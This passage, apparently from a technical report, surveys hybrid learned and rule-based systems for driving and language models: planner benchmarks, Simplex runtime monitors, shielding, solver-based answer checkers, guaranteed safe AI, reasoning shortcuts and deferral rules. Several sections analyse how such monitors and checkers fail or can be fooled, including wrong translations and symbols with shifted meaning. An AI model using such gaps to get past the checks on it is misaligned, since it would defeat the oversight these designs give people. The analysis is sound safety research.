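Changing the traffic reversed the order of PDM-Closed and the two best learned planners on the hard cases, but PDM-Closed kept a small lead on the random cases. The change did not favor every learned planner, since RasterModel also did worse.

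Peng and colleagues conclude that the new traffic gives a fairer comparison. It resembled the recordings more closely in the variety of movements and in how near cars came to colliding. But the recording of the human driver, which can't react, gained about 17 points on the hard cases. If the other cars behave as they did in the recording, a car that repeats the human's path will fit in with them, and so will a planner that learned to imitate such paths. Real traffic also resembles the recordings, so some of this advantage would remain on real roads. The rest may have come from training the planners and the traffic on similar data.

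### Better rules and a faster language model

In *RAD-LAD*, Ghosh, Narasimhan and colleagues (2026) improved both types of planner. Their rule-based planner, RAD, extends PDM-Closed. It searches for a new route at every step, considers neighbouring lanes and relaxes some rules when the way is blocked. It can also choose from typical paths extracted from human driving, so not all of its options are hand-written.

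RAD scored 80.5 on the hard cases and 72 on interPlan, compared with 75.2 and 42 for PDM-Closed. Ghosh and colleagues point out that the hard cases were selected because PDM-Closed had failed on them. Many were hard only for a planner that couldn't change lanes. The same selection probably lowered PDM-Closed's scores relative to the learned planners in Peng and colleagues' test, but it does not explain why PDM-Closed's score fell when the traffic changed.

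The learned planner, LAD, includes a small language model that receives a list of objects and lanes instead of camera images. During training, it also learned to answer questions about traffic and to describe the car's manoeuvres. It scored 70.8 on the hard cases, slightly more than earlier learned planners, and 40 on interPlan. The language training added only about 2 points to its score on the hard cases, compared with nearly 9 from including stationary objects such as barriers and cones in the input.

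LAD can choose a path in 43 milliseconds, or in 102 if it first writes up to ten word fragments of reasoning. This is fast enough to use a language model in the planning loop, but the written reasoning only fills in a template with the type of situation and the current manoeuvre.

Combining RAD and LAD raised the interPlan score from 72 to 74, a gain equivalent to fewer than two of the 80 scenarios. Ghosh and colleagues used the rule-based traffic throughout, so their results don't show whether RAD would keep its lead over learned planners in the traffic that Peng and colleagues introduced.

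### What medicine and driving have in common

None of these studies compared complete systems that go from raw observations to a decision. People translated the findings for DXplain and Exomiser, and the nuPlan simulator gave every planner perfect perception. These comparisons therefore measure inference but not grounding, the step where learned recognisers have their clearest advantage over hand-written rules. Hallgarten and colleagues note that another driving simulator, CARLA, has encouraged work on planners that process sensor data directly.

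A patient's confirmed diagnosis stays the same whichever system proposes it, but the safety of a merge or an overtaking manoeuvre can depend on whether the driver behind gives way. A planner's score therefore depends partly on assumptions about other drivers, which researchers need to check against real traffic.

Exomiser beat the language models on rare diseases while PDM-Closed did badly on rare road scenarios, probably because people had written down the knowledge needed for the diseases but not for the scenarios. A rare disease can have as detailed a profile as a common one, but PDM-Closed had no rule for leaving its lane. RAD recovered most of the lost points once its designers had added one. They knew what kinds of situation interPlan contained and had tried the new rules on other scenarios from it, so RAD's score of 72 is weak evidence of how it would handle a situation they had not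 thought of.

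## Checkers that can reject what a learned component proposes

A car maker can combine learned and rule-based methods by having a learned planner propose each action and a separate program approve, block or replace it, as a validation layer does in Waymo's cars. The checking program only has to recognise dangerous proposals and substitute a safer action, not drive well, so it can be simple enough for engineers to prove correct.

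### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed the best-known version of this design, the *Simplex architecture*. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three components:

- a *high-performance controller*, often a neural network, which normally runs the system but has no safety guarantee;
- a *safe controller*, which is simpler and may do little more than bring the system to a halt;
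- a *runtime monitor*, which decides which of the two is in control.

The monitor must switch to the safe controller before a collision is imminent, because by then the safe controller might be unable to prevent it. Designers therefore work out in advance the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the safe controller can always bring the system to safety. The high-performance controller may keep control only if the system is certain to be in this region at the next check.

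For a car approaching someone who is standing in its lane, the state consists of the distance *d* and the speed *v*, and the safe controller simply brakes. Suppose the monitor checks every *T* seconds, the brakes take τ seconds to respond, and they then slow the car at a rate *b*. In the worst case, the learned controller accelerates at the car's limit, *a*, until the next check. The car travels *vT* + ½*aT*² in that time and reaches a speed of *v* + *aT*. It keeps that speed until the brakes respond and then needs its full braking distance. The learned controller may therefore stay in control only if

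*d* > *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)τ + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*).

At 15 metres per second, with *T* = 0.1, τ = 0.2, *a* = 2 and *b* = 7.5, the right-hand side is 1.5 + 3.0 + 15.4, or about 20 metres. If the person is 40 metres ahead, the learned controller has about 20 metres to slow down or change lanes before the monitor takes over.

This guarantee depends on the value of *b*. On a wet road where the car can slow at only 5 metres per second squared, it needs nearly 28 metres to stop. If the monitor were set for a dry road and took over only at 20 metres, the car could hit the person at about 32 km/h. A monitor always set for a wet road would be safe in both conditions, but on dry roads it would take over about 8 metres earlier than necessary.

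Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, tried to reduce such early takeovers. They calculated recoverable regions for a range of conditions at design time, and their monitor combines these into a region for the current situation. It can also choose among several safe controllers. On a wheeled robot, the monitor took 0.028 milliseconds on average to make a decision and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, less than a tenth of the time between control commands. A car using this method would need a reliable way to detect a wet road.

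Jäger and colleagues also compare Simplex with two alternatives. A *safety filter* changes an unsafe action as little as possible instead of handing over control, but it may have to solve a hard optimisation problem before every command, and it can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region. *Blending* gradually shifts weight from one controller to the other. It produces smoother movements but is hard to prove safe because the two controllers can cancel each other out. For example, if one steers left around a person and the other steers right, their average goes straight ahead, towards the person.

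A monitor is also useful when a network answers late. Nesti and colleagues point out that graphics processors shorten a network's average response time but make response times vary. They ran the network and the safety functions in isolated parts of one computer so that a safe controller could take over if the network missed a deadline. They tested the design on a small rover and an inverted pendulum, which falls over quickly without constant correction.

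### Shielding

Simplex temporarily replaces the learned controller. *Shielding*, which Alshiekh and colleagues introduced in 2018 for reinforcement learning, can leave the controller in place but remove unsafe actions before it chooses. Without a shield, the errors a program makes while learning its policy (its rule for choosing actions) could include collisions.

Suppose a road consists of cells, and a car can move at up to three cells per step. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one or keep it the same, and then it moves that many cells. It must not reach the cell where a person is standing. A program can work out the shield as follows:

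1. It marks every state in which the car has reached the person's cell.
2. It marks every state from which all the available actions lead to a marked state. For example, a car at speed 2 with the person one cell ahead can slow only to speed 1, which still takes it into the person's cell.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no new states to mark. A car at speed 3 with the person three cells ahead gets a mark on the next pass, because slowing to 2 leaves it one cell away at speed 2.

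The shield removes any action that leads to a marked state. A car at speed 3 may keep its speed or slow down when it is seven cells away, but it must slow down at six. If the person can also move, the program treats them as an opponent in a game. It then marks a state if, for every action the car could take, the person has a move that leads to a marked state.

In another version, the policy chooses first and the shield replaces the choice only if it is unsafe. In both versions, the car can learn without breaking its specification, as long as the specification and the model of the road are right. A policy that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid the actions the shield blocked, so it could be dangerous without one. The number of states is another problem. If each road user can be in any of 100 positions, each additional road user multiplies the number of states by 100.

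### The cost of needless interventions

A checker that stops the car whenever safety is in any doubt prevents collisions but makes the car useless, and sudden stops can be dangerous in traffic. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured these drawbacks in simulation and tried to reduce them.

They started from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which guards against obstacles that a neural network misses. Its checker groups lidar points by their geometry without classifying them. It is certain to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If, for illustration, *k* is 0.01 and *b* is 0.3 metres, an adult is tall enough at any distance that matters, but an object 0.4 metres high is certain to be detected only within 10 metres. With the brakes and delays from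 the earlier example, and ignoring possible acceleration, a car can stop in that distance only from about 37 km/h or less, so the detection limit also limits the car's safe speed.

Perception Simplex treats everything in its field of view as if it were in the car's path. Synergistic Simplex also uses the learned system's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes fully for an obstacle in the car's own lane but only releases the accelerator for one in the next lane.

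Bansal and colleagues imitated a missed detection by recording a learned driver on an empty road and replaying its actions with an obstacle present. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unchecked car hit it in all ten runs, and neither checked version did. When the obstacle was in the next lane, no version hit it. The unchecked car finished all ten of those runs, the older checked design finished one, and Synergistic Simplex finished seven. Synergistic Simplex avoided most of the older design's needless stops, although its completed runs took about 15 seconds instead of 10.5.

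Ten runs are too few to establish a collision rate, and the replay made the unchecked car's collisions inevitable. The case for safety therefore rests on the proof, which assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. It doesn't cover someone wheeling a bicycle across the road, and Bansal and colleagues describe crossing road users as an open problem.

The lane information also introduces a risk. If the learned system puts a person in the wrong lane, Synergistic Simplex may only release the accelerator where the older design would have braked. Bansal and colleagues rightly reply that a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway and that neither design's guarantee covers it, but their own formula shows that the new design does worse than the older one when lane and obstacle detection fail together. Suppose a lane fault alone leads to an accident 10 per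 cent of the time, a missed obstacle leads to one 90 per cent of the time if there is no checker, and a lane fault misleads the new checker half the time. If both faults occur, the probability of an accident is 91 per cent without a checker, 10 per cent with the older design and about 50 per cent with the new one. Such double faults may not be rare, because the same network produced both outputs in these experiments, and glare or heavy rain could affect both.

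A checker can also send information back to the planner. In nuPlan, where the planner can accept new constraints, Bansal and colleagues had the checker report the obstacle to the planner instead of just stopping the car. The planner then found a way past the obstacle in 29 of 39 runs. This works only if the planner responds before the car enters the braking zone.

Grosvenor and colleagues argue that a learned component's confidence in its own proposals can't replace an independent check, though some designers would rather rely on it. Their reasons are that a network can report high confidence in a wrong answer under conditions it wasn't trained on, and that a self-assessment has the same blind spots as the model.

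### Language models with solvers

In a similar arrangement for text, a language model translates a problem into logic, and a solver or proof checker decides what follows. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) applies this to each step of a model's written reasoning. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses the Lean proof checker to check the actions an AI agent proposes to take with its software tools. The deduction can be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but the translation into logic can still be wrong.

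Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, sells such a system, called Automated Reasoning checks. A language model first turns a company's policy document into variables and rules, which people can review. When a chatbot answers a customer's question, three language models translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. If all three translations agree, a solver checks whether the rules and premises prove the conclusion, contradict it or do neither.

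*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, mostly at AWS, gives the example of a park with complicated prices. A senior with $35.40 wants to visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this is not enough. That would be true if the visitor could not buy park credit. The low-season price is $37.50, a 40 per cent discount and a $10 processing fee bring it to $32.50, and tax raises it to $35.75. But the visitor may also buy $15 of park credit for $9. This reduces the discount to 25 per cent and raises the price to $38.125, of which $23.125 remains to pay in cash after the credit is used. Including the $9 spent on credit, the total is $32.125, or $35.34 with tax. The solver found this possibility and reported that the chatbot's answer did not follow, whereas two Claude models from 2025 had accepted it.

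An and colleagues also compared the system with other checkers on 563 answers, testing each answer three times. About a third of the answers were wrong.

| Checker | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations must agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 5.6% |
| AWS, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 32.4% | 5.4% | 7.6% |
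| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% | 7.3% |
| LINC, an earlier system with a solver | 6.6% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

An and colleagues summarise the AWS result as 99.4 per cent "soundness", because only 10 of 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. A checker that never approved anything would score 100 per cent on this measure. The last column matters more to someone relying on an approval, and the AWS system was only slightly better than the judges in that column. Those results also depend on how often the chatbot is wrong, so fewer of the approvals would be mistaken if it were wrong less often than in this test.

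AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeated the figure. In An and colleagues' test, the strictest version detected 14.9 per cent of correct responses, and its accuracy in the usual sense, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4 per cent. The advertised figure may refer to soundness instead.

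The test used rules that nobody had reviewed. In a case study of an airline's refund policy, several hours of human review raised the share of correct answers approved from 25 to 45.5 per cent, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. The study had only 62 test cases, and the reviewers had used some of them while revising the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) also says that results depend on how well the customer defines the policy, and describes tools meant to make that easier.

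Low approval rates are less of a problem if the chatbot can try again. A language model used feedback from the solver to revise its answers to questions about real companies' policies, and the share the system approved rose from 9 to 46 per cent in three rounds. But the same system provided the feedback and judged the revisions, so this doesn't show how many of the new approvals were right.

Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is fast enough for approving a refund but too slow for braking a vehicle. A check also covers only what the policy's variables represent. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to submit homework late. If no variable records whether the note is genuine, the system may find the claim valid. According to the same page, the system only reports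 its findings, so the customer's own software has to block an answer.

### Checking the translation

A sentence can have more than one logical meaning. "Every student read a book" may mean that they all read the same book or that each read a book, possibly a different one. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks a language model's translation of a sentence into a logical formula without using a language model as the judge. A program uses a hand-written grammar of English to derive the sentence's possible meanings, and a solver tests whether the formula is equivalent to any of them. If the program can't complete the analysis, it abstains.

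One test paired each of 2,000 long sentences with a formula. Half of the formulas were correct, and the rest each contained one deliberate error, such as a reversed implication. The checking program classified all of them correctly. The best language-model judge accepted 98.8 per cent of the correct formulas but rejected only half of the wrong ones. The judges and translators in these experiments were small models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, so current large models would probably do better.

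Clark and Katz then used the program as a gate between the translators and a rule-based reasoner, which answered questions from three standard benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions answered without the gate | Of those, correct | Questions answered with the gate | Of those, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 90% | 85.2% | 25.5% | 100% |
| RuleTaker | 96% | 88.4% | 70.2% | 100% |
| PrOntoQA | 52% | 98.6% | 56.7% | 100% |

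The gate removed every error, but on ProofWriter it also blocked most of the questions. A single uncertified sentence blocks the whole problem. If each sentence independently had a 90 per cent chance of being certified, only about 35 per cent of ten-sentence problems would get through.

These benchmarks use simple, regular English, and the researchers had to adapt the program to each one's conventions. Even so, the grammar sometimes allowed a meaning that people would not intend, such as reading sentences like "some sensor is not working" as "no sensor is working". A safety manual has longer sentences and more implied context. *VeriTrans* (2026), which describes another translation system, leaves the problem of meaning out of its scope because solving it generally requires domain knowledge or human judgment.

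### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a general form of this approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

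For the car, the world model would cover braking, road surfaces and how people move, and the specification might limit the probability of hitting someone to one in a billion per hour. The verifier would have to prove that the car's software stays within that limit. The switching condition above applies the same idea on a small scale, with an equation of motion as its world model.

The most serious objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that nobody has models or measurements detailed enough to predict the effects of an AI system on people or living cells. Supporters reply that a model can allow for everything that might happen instead of predicting exactly what will, and that a monitor can switch to a safe controller if observations fall outside the model. This is a good answer for a machine in a controlled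 setting, but on a street it leads to needless interventions, because a car whose model allows for anyone on the pavement running into the road at any moment will have to drive very slowly past every bus stop.

Critics of the specification doubt that anyone can define harm in mathematical terms. The usual reply is to begin with narrow requirements, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and to let AI systems help draft more complex ones for people to review. Narrow requirements are more practical, but they don't rule out harms that nobody listed, and even experts often make errors in short specifications.

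Proving properties of large neural networks is still far beyond current tools, but a verifier doesn't always have to analyse the network. The AI system can submit a plan or program with a proof, and a small checker can confirm the proof regardless of how the system found it. The case for this approach has become much stronger since 2024, because language models can now prove difficult theorems and verify large amounts of software. The case is weaker for recognisers, because proving that an image contains a person would require a formal definition of a person in terms of pixels, and none exists.

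In 2024, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on these ideas. Since then, proofs have become much easier to produce, but world models and specifications still take expert work. The closest working examples are narrow systems such as collision avoidance for aircraft, where a few numbers describe the situation. Nobody appears to have shown that all three parts work together for a general-purpose AI system.

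### When the symbols mean the wrong thing

A checker can receive false facts because of random recognition errors or because training gave a symbol the wrong meaning without causing visible errors. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) analysed the second problem, known as a *reasoning shortcut*, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*. A hybrid system takes a reasoning shortcut when it gives the right answers and obeys its rules, but its symbols don't correspond to the things they are named after.

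This can happen when developers train a recogniser through the rules. They label each image only with the correct action, so the network has to learn when symbols such as "pedestrian" should be true. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, give the example of a car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". The network could learn to turn on "red light" for both and never use "pedestrian", and every action would still be right. But if engineers later added an emergency exception that lets the car proceed when there is no pedestrian, the car could proceed even with a pedestrian in its path.

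| Scene | "Pedestrian" | "Red light" | Normal action | Action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light, nobody crossing | False | True | Stop (right) | Go (right) |
| Someone crossing, no red light | False | True | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |

Ordinary test scores would not reveal the problem before the rule changed, and a proof might not either. An engineer could prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the proof would succeed only because "pedestrian" is never true. The system's explanations would also be misleading, since it would report a red light when it stopped for a person.

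*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) illustrates the cause of reasoning shortcuts with handwritten digits. A network receives pairs of digits labelled only with their sum. If the only pairs in its training data are 0 and 6, and 2 and 8, it can classify both digits in the first pair as 3 and both in the second as 5, and still get every sum right. More varied pairs would rule out this shortcut, but not necessarily all others. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) proves that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, or about as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution.

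The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. Andolfi and Giunchiglia gave the network one labelled example of each concept and trained it to place new images near the examples they resembled. On two artificial tasks, this raised its F1 score for concepts, which combines missed detections and false alarms, from 4 to 96 per cent on one and from 25 to 94 per cent on the other. Street scenes are harder, and on a driving task with real traffic rules, *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) reports that training a vision-language model on labelled concepts raised its concept accuracy from 0 to only 37 per cent. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the concepts, the hybrid's decisions got worse, although its rules had not changed.

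Large models that have learned what "pedestrian" means may avoid some of these shortcuts, but they don't always base their statements on the image. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) found that vision-language models often gave confident driving advice without an image, and sometimes reported hazards that weren't there, such as a wet road, when they had one. On negated questions, the best model scored 56.8 per cent, close to chance. A checker that relied on such a model could use a correct formula and still calculate the wrong stopping distance.

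Zheng and colleagues recommend that a recogniser always give the rules its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions in which its output is reliable, along with a label such as "pedestrian". They also recommend that it be able to answer "unknown". This helps with doubtful cases, but a network that has learned the wrong meaning for a symbol may still report that symbol with high confidence.

Designers can also give the checker fewer concepts to get wrong. The lidar checker in Perception Simplex has no symbol for "pedestrian" or "cyclist", so it can't confuse them, and a person wheeling a bicycle counts as an obstacle however the recogniser classifies them. But a checker with so few concepts can't tell which obstacles matter, which is why the vehicle stopped so often for obstacles in the next lane. Synergistic Simplex avoided most of those stops by adding the concept of a lane, but this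 introduced another fact that a neural network can get wrong.

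## Calling slower inference when the fast answer is doubtful

A Simplex-type monitor checks every action the fast component proposes. Under *deferral*, by contrast, the fast component handles most cases alone and passes doubtful ones to a slower component or a person. This saves time on easy cases, but designers need a rule for deciding which cases are doubtful.

### The deferral rule

Suppose a recogniser labels the figure ahead "pedestrian" with probability *p*. Acting on the label costs nothing extra if it is right and *E* if it is wrong, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*E*. Passing the case on costs *D*, which covers delay, computation and perhaps somebody's time. The system should therefore defer when

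(1 − *p*)*E* > *D*,

or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *D*/*E*. Chow derived this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), for a recogniser that can reject a case instead of classifying it.

If an error is five times as bad as a deferral, the threshold is 80 per cent. If it is 1,000 times as bad, as hitting someone might be, the threshold is 99.9 per cent. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system does not need the exact value of *p*. With a threshold of 80 per cent, it acts on the label whether *p* is 88 or 96 per cent.

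The probability has to be *calibrated*, at least near the threshold. A calibrated recogniser is right in about 80 per cent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 80 per cent. The rule also treats all errors as equally serious, although labelling a pedestrian "cyclist" may matter much more at 10 metres than at 100.

### When the slow component can also be wrong

Chow's rule implicitly assumes that whoever receives the deferred case gets it right. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) removed that assumption in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the fast and slow components are right about a case, and let *c* be the cost of deferral as a fraction of the cost of an error. The best rule is to defer when *p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*. If the fast component is 55 per cent likely to be right and the slow one 50 per cent, the system should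 keep the fast answer even though it is doubtful.

The fast component's confidence is enough to decide when to call the slow component if the slow one is about equally accurate on all inputs, but it can mislead if the slow one is a specialist. Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small general image classifier with a larger one trained on dogs and only 2 or 4 per cent of the other images. A rule based on the small model's confidence sent pictures of other things to the dog specialist. A rule that used both models' confidence did much better, but it had to run the larger model on every image, so it saved no computation. The team then trained a tiny third network to predict from the small model's output whether the larger one would do better. This also helped, although in one test the tiny network did well on its training images and poorly on new ones.

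Rule-based reasoners are usually specialists too. One with detailed rules about bicycles may have none about horses, so it is unlikely to help when the fast system is unsure about a horse.

A more general approach is to calculate the value of further computation. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) takes its version from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's work of 1991:

value = (expected utility of the best action after computing) − (expected utility of the best action now) − (cost of computing).

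If no available computation has a positive value, the system should stop computing and act. A computation that can't change the action has no value, even if the system's classification is very uncertain. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* applies the same idea to high-stakes medical decisions.

### Expected time and error

Suppose the fast component takes *t*₁ seconds, the slow one takes *t*₂ seconds, and the system defers a fraction *r* of cases to the slow one. The average decision takes *t*₁ + *rt*₂ seconds. The overall error rate is (1 − *r*)*e*₁ + *re*₂, where *e*₁ is the fast component's error rate on the cases that aren't deferred and *e*₂ is the slow component's error rate on the cases that are.

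Suppose a fast recogniser takes 0.05 seconds and, on its own, mislabels 200 of 10,000 people crossing the road. It then defers 1,000 of the 10,000 cases, including 150 of the 200 it would have got wrong, to a reasoner that takes 1 second. The other 50 mistakes remain however good the reasoner is, because those cases are never deferred. If the reasoner gets about 10 per cent of the deferred cases wrong, it adds 100 mistakes, making the total 150, only a quarter fewer than before. A reasoner with an error rate of 1 per cent on an ordinary mix of cases might still get 10 per cent of the deferred cases wrong, because they are the difficult ones.

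The average decision time is 0.15 seconds, but a deferred decision takes 1.05 seconds, in which a car travelling at 15 metres per second covers nearly 16 metres. The average determines how much computing power the system uses, but the car must be able to stop even when a decision takes the longest time. It can shorten its stopping distance by slowing gently while it waits. If it slows at 2 metres per second squared during the extra second and then brakes at 7.5, it needs about 25 metres to stop instead of 30.

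If the slow component is a person, *t*₂ also depends on how many other cases are waiting. When many cars defer at once, as Waymo's did during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, the delay can become much longer than usual.

### Acting safely without settling the question

Salay and Czarnecki propose an architecture in which symbolic reasoning steps in when a fast classifier's answer isn't good enough:

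1. A *normaliser* removes the effects of lighting, viewing angle and similar conditions from the image of an object.
2. A neural network compares the result with typical or remembered examples of each class and gives each class a probability.
3. If the result is too uncertain and there is time, a reasoner considers other hypotheses and works out which yes-or-no questions about the image would distinguish them, such as "Are the person's feet on the ground?"
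4. Fast classifiers answer those questions. If an answer is itself doubtful, the reasoner can investigate it in the same way.

The third step is abduction, which uses the output of recognition as evidence. Because the reasoner's answer overrides the classifier's, Salay and Czarnecki require the reasoner to be right whenever the classifier is right. They state this as a condition for designers to meet and did not demonstrate it in an experiment.

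The car has no time for the third step if someone suddenly appears in front of it. Salay and Czarnecki therefore propose that the classifier report its uncertainty as a *credible set*, the smallest set of classes whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen level α. In their example, a person is walking with a bicycle, and the classifier gives "cyclist" 0.55, "pedestrian" 0.40 and "car" 0.05. The most probable class is wrong, because they count this person as a pedestrian, but the credible set for α = 0.95 is {cyclist, pedestrian}. If the probabilities are calibrated, the true class is in the set at least 95 per cent of the time, so any action that is safe for both classes is safe at least that often.

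Stopping before the lane is safe for either a cyclist or someone walking. Driving through it after 0.7 seconds is safe only for a cyclist, because someone walking would need 2.5 seconds to cross.

This example also shows why a doubtful label doesn't always justify more computation. Suppose a needless stop is a loss of 1 unit and driving into a pedestrian is a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is at least 400 units for driving on and at most 0.6 for stopping, so the car should stop. Even a perfect reasoner could only prevent a needless stop, so its answer is worth at most 0.6 units. Under Chow's rule, with a loss of 1,000 units for any error, the same answer would be worth up to 450 units, because the rule uses the probability that the label is wrong without accounting for whether correcting it would change the action.

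A 95 per cent guarantee is far too weak for driving, since it allows one unsafe action in 20. Raising α to 99 per cent adds "car" to the set, so the action must suit all three classes. Higher levels produce larger sets and more cautious driving. The set contains only classes on the classifier's list, so it gives no protection against an object outside those classes.

Sometimes no action suits every class in the set. Suppose a lorry is close behind the car, and the shape ahead is either a person or an empty cardboard box. It is dangerous to brake hard for a box or to drive on into a person, so further computation is valuable if it can identify the shape. If there is no time for it, the car can compare expected harms. With a 10 per cent chance of a person, a harm of 100 for hitting them and a harm of 5 for braking needlessly in front of the lorry, driving on has an expected harm of 10 and braking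 has one of 4.5. The car should brake, although the shape is probably a box. This choice only minimises expected harm, and the 95 per cent guarantee no longer applies.

Salay and Czarnecki acknowledge this limit and suggest that designers who restrict where the system operates may be able to show that a safe action exists for every possible set of classes. A shuttle that never exceeds 15 km/h on a private road can probably stop for anything. A faster car can keep more options open by slowing down early, while there is still an action that suits both classes.

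### The SOFAI experiment

In *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested a deferral system called SOFAI ("slow and fast AI"). The system had to cross a grid to reach a goal at an unknown position. It lost 4 points for each move and 50 for each violation of a hidden constraint, and gained 10 for reaching the goal. One move in ten went somewhere other than intended.

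The fast solver chose the move that had led to the best results in the past, or a random move some of the time. The slow solver weighed the available moves repeatedly, switching its attention between avoiding penalties and keeping the route short. A third component decided at each step which solver to use:

1. It rated its trust in the fast solver as the lower of two numbers, the solver's confidence in the move and the share of its past moves that had broken no constraint.
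2. It accepted the fast move if trust was above a "risk aversion" setting and the route was going about as well as usual.
3. Otherwise, it checked whether there was enough time left to run the slow solver.
4. If there was, it usually called the slow solver only when the expected gain in reward exceeded the expected time as a share of the time remaining.

This is close to the value-of-computation rule. The first step also improves on using confidence alone, because a solver's high confidence can't make up for a bad record.

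The researchers ran 500 routes on each of ten random grids. These are the averages with the best of the five fast solvers they tried, which moved at random a quarter of the time:

| | Time per route | Reward | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver alone | 1.3 ms | −453 | 12.2 |
| Slow solver alone | 236 ms | −208 | 11.5 |
| SOFAI | 70 ms | −121 | 9.4 |

SOFAI probably beat the slow solver because its fast solver could learn from the slow solver's moves as well as its own. Raising risk aversion from the lowest setting to the highest cut the average number of violated constraints from 1.75 to 0.94. At the highest setting, the second step rejected every fast move that reached it, however high the trust, but the slow solver still made only 34 per cent of the moves, up from 22 per cent.

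SOFAI's time savings are better supported than its gain in reward, which did not recur in the researchers' follow-up. On a faster computer, with the same number of forbidden moves, the slow solver alone averaged a reward of −158 in 101 milliseconds. None of the SOFAI versions they tried did better than −196, although those with the best fast solver took about a third of the time or less and broke fewer constraints.

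The grid also leaves out most of what makes deferral hard in a car. Nothing else moves while SOFAI computes, its current cell is always known, and it can learn where the penalties are by incurring them hundreds of times. A car can't use trial and error to learn where people cross. The experiment also didn't test symbolic inference in the strict sense, since the slow solver follows a psychological model of human choice and takes its estimates from reinforcement learning.

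*Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes a version of SOFAI that includes symbolic inference. The fast component is a language model trained to write plans for puzzles such as stacking blocks, and the slow one is a conventional planning program. A validator simulates each plan from the language model, and the system calls the planner if the plan doesn't reach every goal. The decision to call the planner therefore depends on an exact check, so the language model doesn't have to judge its own work.

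Over 600 problems, the language model alone produced a correct plan 71 per cent of the time and took 2.2 seconds on average. The planner LPG, intended as the slow component, solved every problem in 0.7 seconds. The two together also solved every problem, in 2.4 seconds, and found the shortest plan 76 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for LPG alone. With a different planner, which often ran out of time, the combination was faster and more often correct than the planner alone. Whether deferral helps depends on which two components a designer combines.

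### Waymo's architecture

Waymo's cars also combine fast and slow components, but Waymo does not describe a rule for when one should defer to the other. Waymo says that the fast network, which fuses sensor data, and the slower vision-language model both feed a third network, the *world decoder*, which predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. The full-sized models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to imitate them.

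The vision-language model supplies what Waymo calls "hints", such as what a police officer's hand signals mean at a collision. The fast network handles immediate control, so the car presumably does not have to wait for a hint before braking. The fast network also does not have to detect when its own output is unreliable, although the world decoder has to learn how much weight to give each hint.

Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains why Waymo did not use a vision-language model alone. The company had built a research prototype, EMMA, that went straight from camera images to a driving path. It handled complicated scenes well, but such models generate their output piece by piece, which makes response times long and unpredictable. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-CEO, gave the example of something appearing from behind a parked car,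 when "milliseconds really matter". The models can also misjudge where objects are, overlook them or report ones that aren't there. Separate modules are also easier to test, because engineers who know what is in a scene can check whether the fast network listed all of it.

A separate validation layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. It has the same role as the monitor in Simplex, but Waymo says it is AI-based and incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. It may therefore be much harder to prove correct than a stopping-distance formula.

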